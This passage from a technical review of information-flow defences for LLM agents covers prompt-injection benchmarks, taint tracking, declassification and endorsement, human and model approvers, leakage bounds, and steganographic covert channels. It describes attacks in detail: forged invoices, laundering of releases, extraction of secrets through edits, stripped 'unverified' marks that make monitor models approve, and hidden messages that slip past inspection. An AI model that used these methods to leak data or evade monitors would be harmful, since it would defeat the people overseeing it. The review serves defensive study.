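A score such as two in 1,296 counts attacks that the labels stopped together with attacks that could never have worked. Garby and colleagues checked, for each of the 144 pairs of tasks and injections in the banking test, whether the program for the user's task would contain the actions the attacker needed. In 97 pairs it would not. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent payments, the program has no step that sends money, so an injected request cannot make it send any. The labels could have made a difference in at most the remaining 47 pairs.

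Even that probably overstates how much the policies contributed to the result. When CaMeL ran without them, the attacker succeeded in only five of the 622 attacked runs that finished, by Garby and colleagues' counts. Three of the five were among the 47 harder pairs. In the other two, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named, so the plan was fixed but included nearly everything an attacker might want. With the policies on, none of the attacks succeeded.

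Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the two defences separately on all four AgentDojo settings. Their agent writes a complete plan for each request and can't revise it. The plan alone let through 4 of 949 attacks (0.4%), all in a single banking task. Adding label checks reduced this to zero. The checks also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 53% to 29%, mostly because they rejected plans that fed an outside tool's output into a more trusted action.

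The labels stopped only four attacks and reduced the finished work by almost half, but the benchmark probably understates their benefit. Its attacks mostly consist of instructions, which an agent with a fixed plan is good at ignoring. Girrens and Wang point out that an attacker may not need instructions. An invoice with the wrong account number contains no command, and an agent that follows its plan perfectly will pay it. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would concentrate on such values, so a plan alone would probably let through more than 0.4%.

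TypeGuard and tacit are some evidence that checks can secure an agent without a fixed plan. Both let the agent write new code after it has seen untrusted data, so they can't rely on a plan made beforehand. Their good results depend mainly on their type checks, and presumably also on the models' own resistance to injected text.

A fixed plan does very little to protect secrets when there is no attacker. If the manager asks the assistant to send the staffing report to D, the plan will include that step, and only a check on who may read the data will detect that the report draws on the salaries.

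### Influence that a tracker can miss

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that ordinary taint tracking fails on language models because data can influence an output without leaving recognisable text in it. They give three examples. An agent restates a confidential patient note in polished language, so no phrase from the note remains. A poisoned search result makes an agent choose a different tool, although the result's text need not appear in the call. A confidential forecast that an agent saved in one session appears in a report several days later.

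The NeuroTaint tool reads an agent's log after the run and looks for signs that a suspicious source influenced a tool call. It searches for copied text, then partial overlap, then similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. It also records what went into memory, so that it can connect a later session to an earlier one.

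Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these cases and raised 16 false alarms, while a baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for the baseline.

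The false alarms are a fair criticism of cautious tracking. If an agent reads a web page and then writes a report, a tracker without access to the model's internals has to treat the report as influenced by the page. The 92 missed cases are much weaker evidence against it. As Costa and colleagues describe it, FIDES gives the context's label to every reply, including one that chooses a tool. A poisoned search result in the context should therefore make that choice untrusted, however little of the result's text survives. The baseline instead checked for a path from a known source tool to a known sensitive tool. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and suggests a problem with how it was connected.

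NeuroTaint audits runs that have already finished, so it can help an office find out how a salary got into a report, but it can't stop the report from leaving. If it ran before each action, its 13 misses would matter more, because an attacker could look for similar cases. Ten of the misses involved repeated rewording or delayed use of stored text, and three involved influence on the choice of action. A cautious join raises many more false alarms but has no similarity threshold for an attacker to stay below.

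Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that an agent can disclose a secret through the text it leaves unchanged. In one of their tests, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and false statements about a person and asks the agent to tidy it up. The agent deletes the false statements, so the outsider can tell which ones are true even though the agent has written nothing confidential. Their three new attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent instructed to check identity and consent before sharing anything. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3% from the same agent.

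The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, puts the check in code that intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares the records with the proposed output and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". In tests, between 0 and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. On a live agent connected to Gmail and the document service Notion, FlowSeal cut the leak rate for the tidying request from 34.7% to zero.

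They compared it only with defences that relied on the model to recognise a privacy problem, not with FIDES. In Costa and colleagues' design, ordinary code makes FIDES's checks, although Shim and colleagues say the model does. FIDES might well have blocked the tidying request. To decide what to delete, the planning model would have to inspect the records or an unrestricted answer based on them. Its choice of entries would then carry the records' label, which doesn't include the outsider as a permitted reader. But this works only if somebody has configured FIDES to treat deleting a line from a shared page as sending information to everyone who can see the page. People could easily overlook this, since they don't usually think of deletion as a way of sending anything.

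### Labels in memory

Labels also have to persist after the run ends. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent retrieves Monday's details without a label, it will treat the attacker's number as information it already had.

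SPA stores the saved value, its label and a short description separately. The planning model writes the description on Monday, before any tool has returned untrusted text. On Tuesday it sees only the description and the format of the data, which is enough to identify the invoice the user means. The plan can then include a step that fetches the saved value, which keeps its label from Monday. SPA checks the whole plan, including both branches of every condition, before it runs, and refuses the payment if the payment tool requires a trusted account number.

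To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests needed earlier results. When the needed result was in memory, the agent retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Hiding the saved data from the planner therefore did little to stop the agent from retrieving it. The label checks again did far more harm, reducing completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%.

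The test provides less evidence about security. With label checks, 0.2% of attacks counted as successes, and these included two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. But even when Girrens and Wang turned the checks off and showed the planner everything in memory, only 0.6% succeeded. They acknowledge that the attack was a weak test of this danger, because few of the injected instructions would matter in a later request.

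Labelled memory would suit the salary assistant, which compares each week's costs with the previous week's. The assistant could save each week's total for the next comparison, which neither Lampson's rule nor Denning's would have allowed. The total would have to keep the same permitted readers until the assistant retrieves it the following Friday.

### What more permissive tracking gives up

Several researchers have tried to give replies less restrictive labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the messages in the context that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone and gives it only their labels. If the salary file did not influence the original reply, the new one does not carry the salaries' label, and no salary can be copied into it because the file was not in the model's input the second time.

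The selection can still leak information, because the method looks at every message, including the salary file, before choosing which to keep. If it tends to keep the file when a salary is unusual and drop it otherwise, the label reveals information about the salaries. This is another implicit flow. It is usually small, but it prevents the method from offering the simple guarantee of the cautious join.

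RTBAS, another system that Costa and colleagues discuss, estimates influence from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model weighted each part of the text, or uses another model to judge it. Either estimate can be wrong, and if untrusted text can affect it, an attacker can influence which labels are kept. FlowSeal also relies on a model for the hardest judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate checking model wrongly answers "safe".

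Finer labels, such as a separate one for each field of an email, let the agent use a trustworthy date without trusting the message, and they weaken no guarantee if all the labels are right. But a person or program has to supply many more of them. Costa and colleagues take an email's readers from its address lines, and they note that people may have shared the email more widely, in which case the label is too strict. A label that is too permissive is more dangerous. If a tool labels a salary column as public, every later check will treat the salaries as public, even if the checks themselves work correctly.

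None of these refinements would let the manager's colleagues read the staffing report, because its cost figures depend on the salaries. A more accurate tracker can establish that a note about the meeting room did not depend on the salaries and release it to D, but it will also detect the report's dependence on them more reliably.

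## Declassification and endorsement, the deliberate exceptions

The manager's colleagues can learn about staff costs only if somebody makes an exception to the labels. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised release of information derived from secret data. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted. Both operations lower a label. Ordinary computation never does this, because a join either raises a label or leaves it unchanged.

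Most useful systems need exceptions like these. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give two examples: publishing the average salary from a secret database, and releasing secret information to a buyer who has paid for it. Endorsement is needed for ordinary tasks too, such as paying a bill, where the account number comes from an outsider but the assistant must still pass it to the payment tool. Without endorsement, the salary assistant could never use a fact from an outside email in an action that matters.

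An exception also gives attackers a way around the labels if they can get it to release more than the office intended.

### Releasing an average salary

Sabelfeld and Sands classify definitions of safe release by whether they address what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, or when. For example, the office might decide that the staffing report its colleagues receive may include the average salary.

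To define what the report may reveal, we can compare pairs of salary files, as noninterference does, but only pairs with the same average. Let s₁ and s₂ be two salary files, p the other material and R the report. The requirement is

if avg(s₁) = avg(s₂), then R(s₁, p) = R(s₂, p).

Colleagues can then learn the average and nothing else about the salaries. Now take an office with three employees and this program:

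```
salary2 := salary1
salary3 := salary1
average := declassify((salary1 + salary2 + salary3) / 3)
```

The last line releases an average, which the office allows. But the first two lines have overwritten two of the salaries, so the "average" is what the first employee earns. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, call this a laundering attack. Their definition, delimited release, rules it out by requiring the same output for any two files whose salaries have the same average when the program starts. Salaries of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 have the same average as three salaries of 50,000, but this program outputs 40,000 for the first file and 50,000 for the second.

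An attacker can do this to an agent without tampering with a program. If the assistant lets an email determine whose pay goes into the average, a contractor can ask for the average pay of engineers who joined in March and learn the salary of the only one who did. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same problem with credit cards. A shop's policy may allow four digits of a card number in its records without specifying who chooses them. An attacker who asks for different digits at each purchase ends up with the whole number.

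The office may also want to control where releases happen. A common arrangement sends every release through a declassifier, a designated part of the system that does what the manager does for the salaries. Delimited release doesn't enforce this. It accepts a program that publishes the average on an ordinary line, as long as a line declassifying the average appears somewhere in the program's text, even in a branch that never runs. An auditor who read only the marked lines would miss the actual release.

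Rules about when information may be released usually tie the release to another event. For example, the office might release the average only after payroll has corrected the month's figures. Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* that preventing laundering requires defences along several of these dimensions at once, and they combine limits on what may be released with limits on where the release may happen.

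The salary assistant could do the same with fairly little effort. Ordinary code computes the average from the whole file and releases only that number. The model then writes the colleagues' report in a conversation that has never contained the salary file, so the wording can depend on the average but on no other fact about the salaries, however the model behaves. But the report can't mention anything else the model would have noticed in the file, such as a jump in overtime.

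Definitions of what a program releases treat everything a reader could work out in principle as released, even if working it out is infeasible. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, a program declassifies a hash of a password, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and then publishes the password itself. If no other password has the same hash, the hash determines the password, so under delimited release the second step reveals nothing new. Sabelfeld and Sands propose that a permitted release should never mask another leak, and they list delimited release among the definitions that fail this test.

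### Keeping outsiders out of the decision

Robust declassification deals with who controls a release. It requires that attackers can't influence what a program releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define it by comparing an attacker who only watches with one who also interferes. For the office, let e stand for everything an outsider can alter, such as the week's emails. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the report is robust if, for all salary files s₁ and s₂ and all emails e and e′,

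if R(s₁, e) = R(s₂, e), then R(s₁, e′) = R(s₂, e′).

In other words, if an outsider can't tell two salary files apart with one set of emails, then no other emails will help.

A report that always states the company-wide average salary, and nothing else about pay, satisfies this condition. A report fails it if an email can choose which department's average appears. Suppose two salary files have the same average for engineering but different averages for sales. An email naming engineering produces identical reports from the two files, but an email naming sales produces different ones. A report also fails if an email can determine whether the average appears at all.

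Myers and colleagues enforce the property with a type system that lets a program declassify a value only if the value is trusted and only trusted data determined whether the program reached the declassification. Costa and colleagues point out that FIDES's rule about trusted actions, used without the rule about readers, has a similar effect.

Robustness does not limit how much a program releases. A program that publishes the entire salary file every Friday, whatever the emails contain, is robust. An office using a robust program still has to examine what the program does, but only for the case where no attacker interferes.

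Robust declassification is also too strict for systems that exist to answer outsiders. On a login page, for example, a stranger's password guess determines what the page reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore add endorsement, in which the program declares that it will treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. A weaker property, qualified robustness, allows that data to influence what is released.

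But an attacker can abuse endorsement to learn secrets. Suppose a contractor who can't read the salary file sends a quote that gives the price as "your lead engineer's monthly salary plus one dollar". If the assistant works out the figure, endorses it as the contractor's own quote and sends a confirmation that includes it, the contractor learns the salary. The confirmation seems safe to send because people normally know what they quoted.

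Transparent endorsement prevents attackers from getting data endorsed if they can't read it. Nonmalleable information flow, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden introduced in 2017, requires both transparent endorsement and robust declassification. Each condition closes a gap the other leaves, since an attacker may use endorsement to influence a release or use secret data to influence an endorsement.

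### Small answers in FIDES

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues add a type to each label so that a policy can make an exception for very small answers. They order the types by how much information each can hold, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. The office's policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no in a decision that would otherwise require trusted data. An attacker can pass at most three bits through a choice from a list of eight categories.

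The person who writes the policy decides in advance which sizes to accept. An auditor can see from the labels that an untrusted yes or no reached an action. But Garby and colleagues object that a harmless exception and a real leak have the same kind of label, so nothing in a particular run distinguishes them. No one has measured how often that matters, because Costa and colleagues left the exception, which most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need, out of their evaluation.

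Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to cause a prompt injection, which seems right because it has no room for an instruction. But a short answer can still be important. A fraudster may need only a false "yes" to the question "Has the department head approved this refund?", and an office that accepts all yes-or-no answers would accept that one too. The exception therefore works best for questions where a wrong answer would do little harm, such as whether the agent should look at an email again.

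### Endorsement as a line of code

In LLMbda, a program makes an exception with a command called `endorse`. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories. The email tool accepts only trusted subject lines, so the program endorses the category before using it as the subject of a reply.

The command changes only the integrity half of a label. If a program asks for integrity i, and the value already has confidentiality c, then

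label(result) = pc ⊔ ⟨i, c⟩.

A secret that the program endorses therefore stays secret, so LLMbda's secrecy guarantee still holds after endorsement. Garby and colleagues' proof also works with the two halves of the label exchanged. That would give a `declassify` command, which the office would need to release the average salary. Using this command could not make untrusted data count as trusted.

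The pc in the formula limits who can use the command. If a program builds code from an untrusted email and runs it, pc is untrusted throughout that code. Any `endorse` there has no effect, because the join makes the result untrusted again.

This protection fails if the program endorsed the email's text before turning it into code, because the code then runs as trusted. Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that prevents such chains by marking everything a program has endorsed and blocking a second endorsement. Another wrapper accepts only values from a fixed list. It has to endorse a value before checking it against the list, because a branch that depends on an untrusted value is itself untrusted. Garby and colleagues have not proved exactly what either wrapper guarantees.

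In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, the planning model decides what to endorse when it writes its program, before it has seen any outside data. This makes the exceptions easy to audit, since each one is a line that somebody could read before the program runs. However, nothing limits how much the model endorses. They acknowledge that a careless planner could endorse everything it reads, and the tools' own checks would then pass it all. The fixed-list wrapper wouldn't suit this agent, because the values the agent most needs to endorse are account numbers and amounts.

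### One release for one field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) narrows the exceptions further by attaching each one to a single field of a single action. Santos-Grueiro calls them declassification, but they are meant to let untrusted data influence an action, so they are endorsements in the sense used here.

Suppose a coding agent reads the log of a failed software test and proposes to edit a file. The log is a reasonable source for the file's name, but not for which tool to use or whether somebody has approved the change. In this system, the model can propose a file path from the log, but it can't grant the path any authority. Trusted code puts the path into a standard form, checks it against the current state of the project and issues a typed release that is valid only for the file-path field. The release records its type, its source, its destination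 and which code issued and checked it. An agent may also quote the log in a comment, where no program acts on it. If a program that can take actions later reads the comment, the quoted text is still untrusted there.

Before an action runs, a gate checks that every important field has proper authority and that the action itself is permitted. When the agent has written something with effects of its own, such as program code or a database command, the gate also requires authorisation for the exact effect. If anything changes after these checks, the authorisation no longer matches and the action can't run.

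In this design, the people who write the policy and the checking code make the decisions, and they leave a much fuller record than in the other two designs. They can still get the checks wrong. For example, a path can lie inside the right project but point to the wrong file. Santos-Grueiro explicitly excludes the completeness of the checks from the system's guarantee, which also requires that no action can bypass the gate.

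In 400 coding episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and no action ran without the required authority. This shows that the gate enforced its rules, but not that the rules authorised only good changes. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 produced readable output whose effect wasn't authorised, and 35 ran with authorisation but didn't solve the task. Lack of authorisation therefore explains failures in at most about 15% of all episodes, compared with about 18% for formatting errors.

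### Paying whatever the document says

Garby and colleagues' banking agent completed fewer tasks when it couldn't endorse anything. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is impossible if the contents must stay untrusted. Two of the three were difficult even with endorsement, so the drop would probably be larger for a more capable agent.

The test shows much less about how much security removing endorsement adds. Both successful attacks happened with GPT-5.2, and Garby and colleagues did not run the version without endorsement on that model. On the two models where they did, every attack failed with or without endorsement. Their claim that removing endorsement blocks the successful attack is sound, because the payment tool requires a trusted recipient and the file's contents are untrusted, but it is a deduction from the rules, not a test result.

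In that attack, a forged file redirects a payment that the user asked for. CaMeL's developers met the same case in their evaluation and placed it outside the attacks they meant to stop. FIDES, with its policies on, refuses such payments, including genuine ones. Garby and colleagues argue that four independent systems left the same cases unresolved, and that this supports treating those cases as the "semantic limit of information-flow defences".

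The agreement between the four is weaker than it sounds, because the remaining cases are of two kinds. The first comes from a quirk of the benchmark: an agent that quotes a hotel review word for word can trigger the automatic check for a successful attack. This accounts for the single failure of the Scala system tacit and one of the cases that FIDES's developers discounted. The second is the payment, which only LLMbda and CaMeL let through. CaMeL had one case of each kind.

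There is a better argument for the limit than the one from four systems. A label records where data came from. If a genuine bill and a forged one arrive in the same file from the same source, they have the same label, so a system that decides by label alone will pay both or neither, however well it tracks data.

That depends on how much the labels record. A file store that noted who last changed each file might give the forged bill a different label from the original. The office can also check the value itself. Trusted code of the kind Santos-Grueiro describes could release an account number to the payment tool only if the number appears in a supplier register that outsiders can't edit. This would block a forged bill with a new account number, but it would also block the first bill from a new supplier until somebody added that supplier by hand.

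Garby and colleagues suggest that the user's delegation justifies the endorsement, because asking the agent to pay the bill in a file authorises it to trust the file. In the attack, the user presumably meant to trust the supplier who sent the bill, but the agent, following the request, treats anyone who can write to the file as that supplier. The payment case therefore shows a limit of defences that rely on source alone. An office can avoid much of this problem wherever it has an independent record to check the bill against.

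### Approval by a person

Where no such record exists, the obvious fallback is to ask a person. According to Garby and colleagues, the developers of TypeGuard suggest asking the user to confirm when a task involves flows that no secure policy would allow. The person who confirms then performs the declassification or endorsement. The manager who reads the Friday report and forwards it already plays this role, since colleagues learn about the salaries only if the manager decides to forward the report.

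The conditions for a safe release also apply when a person approves it. The manager has to approve the exact text that will go out, because an assistant that can still edit the report afterwards could add anything. Santos-Grueiro's rule that any later change cancels the authorisation would also suit human approval. Each approval should cover only one report. An outsider also shouldn't be able to control what the manager sees, which is hard to ensure when the report summarises outsiders' emails.

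A person can go beyond the labels, for example by telephoning the supplier. But Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users tire of being asked, and of attackers who talk users into approving. The best available figure is still from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts.

That 93% isn't by itself evidence that people approve carelessly, since most of the requests were probably harmless. An office needs to know how often people approve requests they should refuse, and an ordinary approval log is nearly useless for measuring that. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a manager who judges every request correctly approves 99.9% of them, while a manager who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The office could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a test request that a careful reader would refuse.

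Fewer prompts would help with fatigue. The salary assistant would ask the manager only about the report and any payment to a new account, and use rules for the rest.

### When the "unverified" mark disappears

An approver also needs to know which claims somebody has checked. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when this information does not reach the approver. The approvers were language models acting as safety monitors, so the results are not evidence about how people approve requests.

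Hu wrote 40 risky requests that would be legitimate only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. Each came with another agent's claim that the action was authorised, marked "unverified". Hu then removed the wording that showed the claim was unverified and kept the claim. Approval rose from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Five of the eleven models tested responded clearly to the mark. The other six approved between 65% and 100% of the requests even with the mark in place, so it offered little protection with those models.

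The mark can be lost without an attacker removing it. In a second experiment, one model summarised the note, another compressed the summary for storage in memory, and a third decided whether to approve the request. With the mark intact, the average probability of approving a risky request was between 0 and 0.05 for the three models Hu tested as approvers. After summarising and compression, it was between 0.57 and 0.81.

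Notes lost their unverified status mostly during memory compression. In a separate check of the individual steps, summarisers dropped the status from 10–13% of notes, while the models that compressed notes for memory dropped it from 36–90%, depending on the model. When Hu substituted a better summariser, which kept the wording 98% of the time instead of 59%, risky approval was still between 0.43 and 0.48.

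The mark made the approvers more cautious but didn't help them tell risky requests from safe ones. With the mark in place, Qwen2.5-14B also refused all 16 safe requests, and after the summarising it refused none. Telling the approvers to reject unverified claims didn't reliably help. Some models followed the instruction, some refused legitimate requests as well, and some kept approving risky ones. Most of the models tested are small by current standards, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

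In information-flow terms, the summariser and the memory had endorsed a claim without anyone deciding to. A taint tracker would have prevented this by keeping the untrusted label on the summary. Hu similarly recommends storing a claim's verification status as structured data attached to the claim.

An office can apply this to its approval screens by having ordinary code print the source and status of each claim beside the assistant's text. If the assistant writes the whole request, it may turn "the contractor's email says the new account is approved" into "the new account is approved", and the manager will see only the second version. For the Friday report, the same screen could show the average salary next to the figure payroll calculated. The manager could then check the number in a few seconds, but would still not know why the assistant chose "steady" over "stable" in the sentence around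 it.

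## How much a permitted output can carry

Suppose the salary assistant writes "steady" when one engineer earns more than 50,000 and "stable" otherwise. A reader who knows this rule learns one bit about the salary file, even though the sentence is true and the manager has checked it. The office can't close this channel without stopping the report, but it can limit how much information the channel carries.

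### From the bill to the report

The bill in Lampson's paper raises the same problem. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form would reduce the information it can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits". For instance, a bill in whole dollars below $1,000 has 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. Reducing this to zero required masking, in which the customer calculates the bill. Lampson thought a trusted intermediary might do the calculation automatically.

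Masking works for a bill because somebody can write the rule for calculating it before the service runs, but nobody has such a rule for a staffing report.

The office can still mask part of the report. Besides having ordinary code calculate the figures, it can turn the report into a form with fixed wording, where the assistant chooses only whether costs are below, on or above budget, whether each of five teams has a low, normal or high workload, and which of eight standard recommendations to make. The form then has 3 × 3⁵ × 8 = 5,832 possible versions. But the assistant can no longer mention anything the form's designer didn't foresee, such as a contractor who has stopped answering emails, and that may be what the manager most needs to know.

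Tool calls can have a fixed form too. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes a gate that lets through only the kinds of call declared in advance. With n permitted kinds, each attempted call has n + 1 possible results, including refusal, so it carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For seven permitted kinds, the limit is 3 bits. This limit holds only if the gate also fixes the contents of each call. Sending an email, for example, is a single kind of call, but an email can contain almost any text.

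### Counting the possible outputs

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program leaks, as opposed to whether it leaks at all. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), considers an attacker who sees a program's output and then gets one guess at the secret. Let V be the attacker's chance of guessing correctly before seeing the output, and V′ the average chance afterwards. The leak, in bits, is

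log₂(V′ / V).

Smith calls −log₂ V the min-entropy of the secret. It measures how uncertain the secret is, and the leak is how much the output reduces that uncertainty.

Now suppose the program has N possible outputs. For each output, the attacker has one best guess. The chance that this output appears and the guess is also right can't be more than V, because no single secret has a higher probability than V. Adding up the N outputs gives V′ ≤ N × V, so

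leak ≤ log₂ N.

Smith proves that a program with N possible outputs and no random choices leaks exactly log₂ N bits if every secret is equally likely. *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs* (Boreale, 2014) states that no program with N possible outputs can leak more than log₂ N bits, even if it makes random choices. The limit therefore applies to a language model however badly it behaves, as long as it has only N possible outputs and the attacker can't observe anything else, such as its timing.

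A yes-or-no answer has two possible outputs, so it leaks at most 1 bit and can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. The staffing form leaks at most 12.5 bits. A customer service agent that picks each reply from 1,000 templates leaks at most about 10 bits per reply. Over 600 replies, however, it can produce 1,000⁶⁰⁰ different sequences, so the limit rises to about 6,000 bits, enough for 23 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

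Researchers had mostly measured leaks with Shannon entropy, which averages over possible outcomes. Smith objects that an average can hide a serious risk. For example, two programs might each handle a secret 64-bit number. The first publishes the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise publishes 1. The second always publishes the last 9 bits. The first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits to guess. Yet the Shannon measure rates the first as slightly safer, with a leak of about 8.2 bits compared with 9 for the second. Smith's measure gives 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second.

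Counting the bits in each answer can be misleading when an attacker gets several answers. "Is this salary exactly 52,000?" and "Is this salary above 52,000?" both have two possible answers, so both count as 1 bit. But twenty questions of the first kind test only twenty salaries, while twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind can pick out one salary from about a million. An office that wants to limit leaks therefore has to count every sequence of answers an attacker could collect, rather than judge each answer separately.

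The count also includes information the office meant to release. In Smith's example, six people vote between two candidates, and one candidate's total is published. There are seven possible totals, and if every combination of votes is equally likely, publishing the total raises the chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64. This counts as a leak of 2.8 bits, even though publishing the total is the purpose of the election.

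### What free text can carry

A one-page free-text report of 500 tokens could carry about 8,300 bits, enough for 32 encryption keys of 256 bits each. This estimate uses the vocabulary of 100,277 tokens that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use to count text in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, which lets each token carry up to 16.6 bits.

Most of those reports would be gibberish, and the manager would reject them. Compression gives a more realistic figure, because text that compresses well is predictable and its writer had little freedom in choosing the words. Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations using a small language model further trained on similar conversations, and the text shrank to 9% of its original size on average. At that rate, a token carries about 1.5 bits and the page about 750. This is only a rough guide to office reports, and the assistant needs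 some of that freedom for the content the manager asked for. Still, 750 bits is enough for almost three encryption keys and is 60 times the limit for the staffing form.

The paper's main experiment tests how much help can fit into a very small output. Claude Haiku, a small model, tried to solve a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Claude Opus, a larger model, answered them, which took 10 bits in total, and Haiku revised its solution. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but Opus could solve, Haiku now solved 23–72% in the easier problem sets and 7–38% in the harder ones.

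Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of this improvement did not come from Opus. Across the eight sets, having Opus answer instead changed the share of problems solved by −4 to +9 percentage points. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, which would not be possible in normal use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Haiku benefits from checking its work than that ten bits can convey much of Opus's knowledge.

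Rinberg and colleagues suggest a design in which the most capable model sends only yes-or-no answers, and a less capable model writes the text that users read. An office could divide the work by access instead of ability. A model that has read the salary file would answer exactly ten yes-or-no questions from a model that hasn't, and the second model would write the report. Whatever its length, the report could carry at most 10 bits about the salaries. It is unclear whether the report would be any good, because Rinberg and colleagues tested only problems with answers they could check, not summaries or advice.

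### Messages that nobody can detect

An office that wants to keep free text could try inspecting each report for hidden messages. Gustavus Simmons described the difficulty in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden who reads everything and will put both in solitary confinement if a message looks like code. They need to hide the plan in messages that look ordinary. This is called steganography, and it hides the existence of a secret message, whereas encryption hides only its content.

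Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that the prisoners can succeed under certain assumptions. In their definition, the warden looks at a series of messages and decides whether they contain anything hidden. Let p₁ be the chance that the warden says yes when they do, and p₀ the chance when they don't. The method is secure if

|p₁ − p₀|

is negligible for every warden with a realistic amount of computing time. The warden may know exactly how the method works and how likely each ordinary message is, and may even choose the hidden text. The warden lacks only the prisoners' key.

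In the 2009 journal version of the paper, the result depends on these assumptions:

- The sender and the receiver share a secret key, and both know the history of their messages.
- One-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Researchers widely believe that they exist.
- The sender can produce samples of what an ordinary next message would look like, given the history.
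- Ordinary messages vary enough that nobody can predict them with near certainty.
- The warden reads the messages but does not change them.

Language models fit the assumptions about samples and variety unusually well, since they can produce many plausible continuations of almost any text. The best methods for language models can hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

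The need for a shared key is a bigger obstacle. An assistant built in good faith has no secret arrangement with a contractor, although someone who broke into the server running the model could supply a key. Von Ahn and Hopper later showed in *Public-Key Steganography* (2004) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret can still send undetectable messages.

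If the theorem's assumptions hold, a report with a hidden message will look as innocent as one without, so an office can't rely on inspection alone. The theorem does not show that a language model could do the necessary calculations on its own while writing a report.

### Filters and budgets

A defender can instead try to make the assumptions false. Requiring outputs to follow a fixed form removes the variety, and a warden who alters messages may destroy anything hidden in them. Hopper and colleagues mention that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random.

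*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes software that does something similar to everything an agent sends. The software removes invisible characters, standardises spacing and replaces synonyms with one standard word, so "stable" might always become "steady". It can also have a language model rephrase the whole message. It keeps a budget for each recipient, which refills at a fixed rate and is used up by messages that might contain hidden data. When the budget runs out, the software delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Metere works for Enclawed, a company in this business, and tested an implementation of the paper's own design.

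To measure what still gets through, Metere hides random bits in messages, passes the messages through the software and has a receiver try to recover the bits. Let X be a hidden bit and Y the bit that the receiver recovers. The residual capacity is their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum covers every combination of x and y. It is 1 if the receiver always recovers the bit and 0 if Y has nothing to do with X. A simpler method would use the share of bits that the receiver gets right, but guessing rarely scores exactly 50% in a limited test. In Metere's tests of hidden word choices, the receiver was right 51.6% of the time. The simpler method would report a leak of about 0.0007 bits for each hidden bit, while the mutual information was zero.

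With every filter on, fourteen of the fifteen hiding methods Metere tried had zero residual capacity. The other method hid data in the average brightness of images, and the software could only limit it to 3 bits per image. The default settings are weaker because they avoid altering legitimate messages. Under them, four of the text methods, including synonym choice, worked perfectly, although the software flagged every attempt.

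A zero in this test means only that one receiver recovered nothing from one method. A method designed to get past these filters might do better, and Metere presents the fifteen methods as a starting set for others to extend. Metere also didn't measure the most powerful filter, rephrasing by a language model, because its results vary each time.

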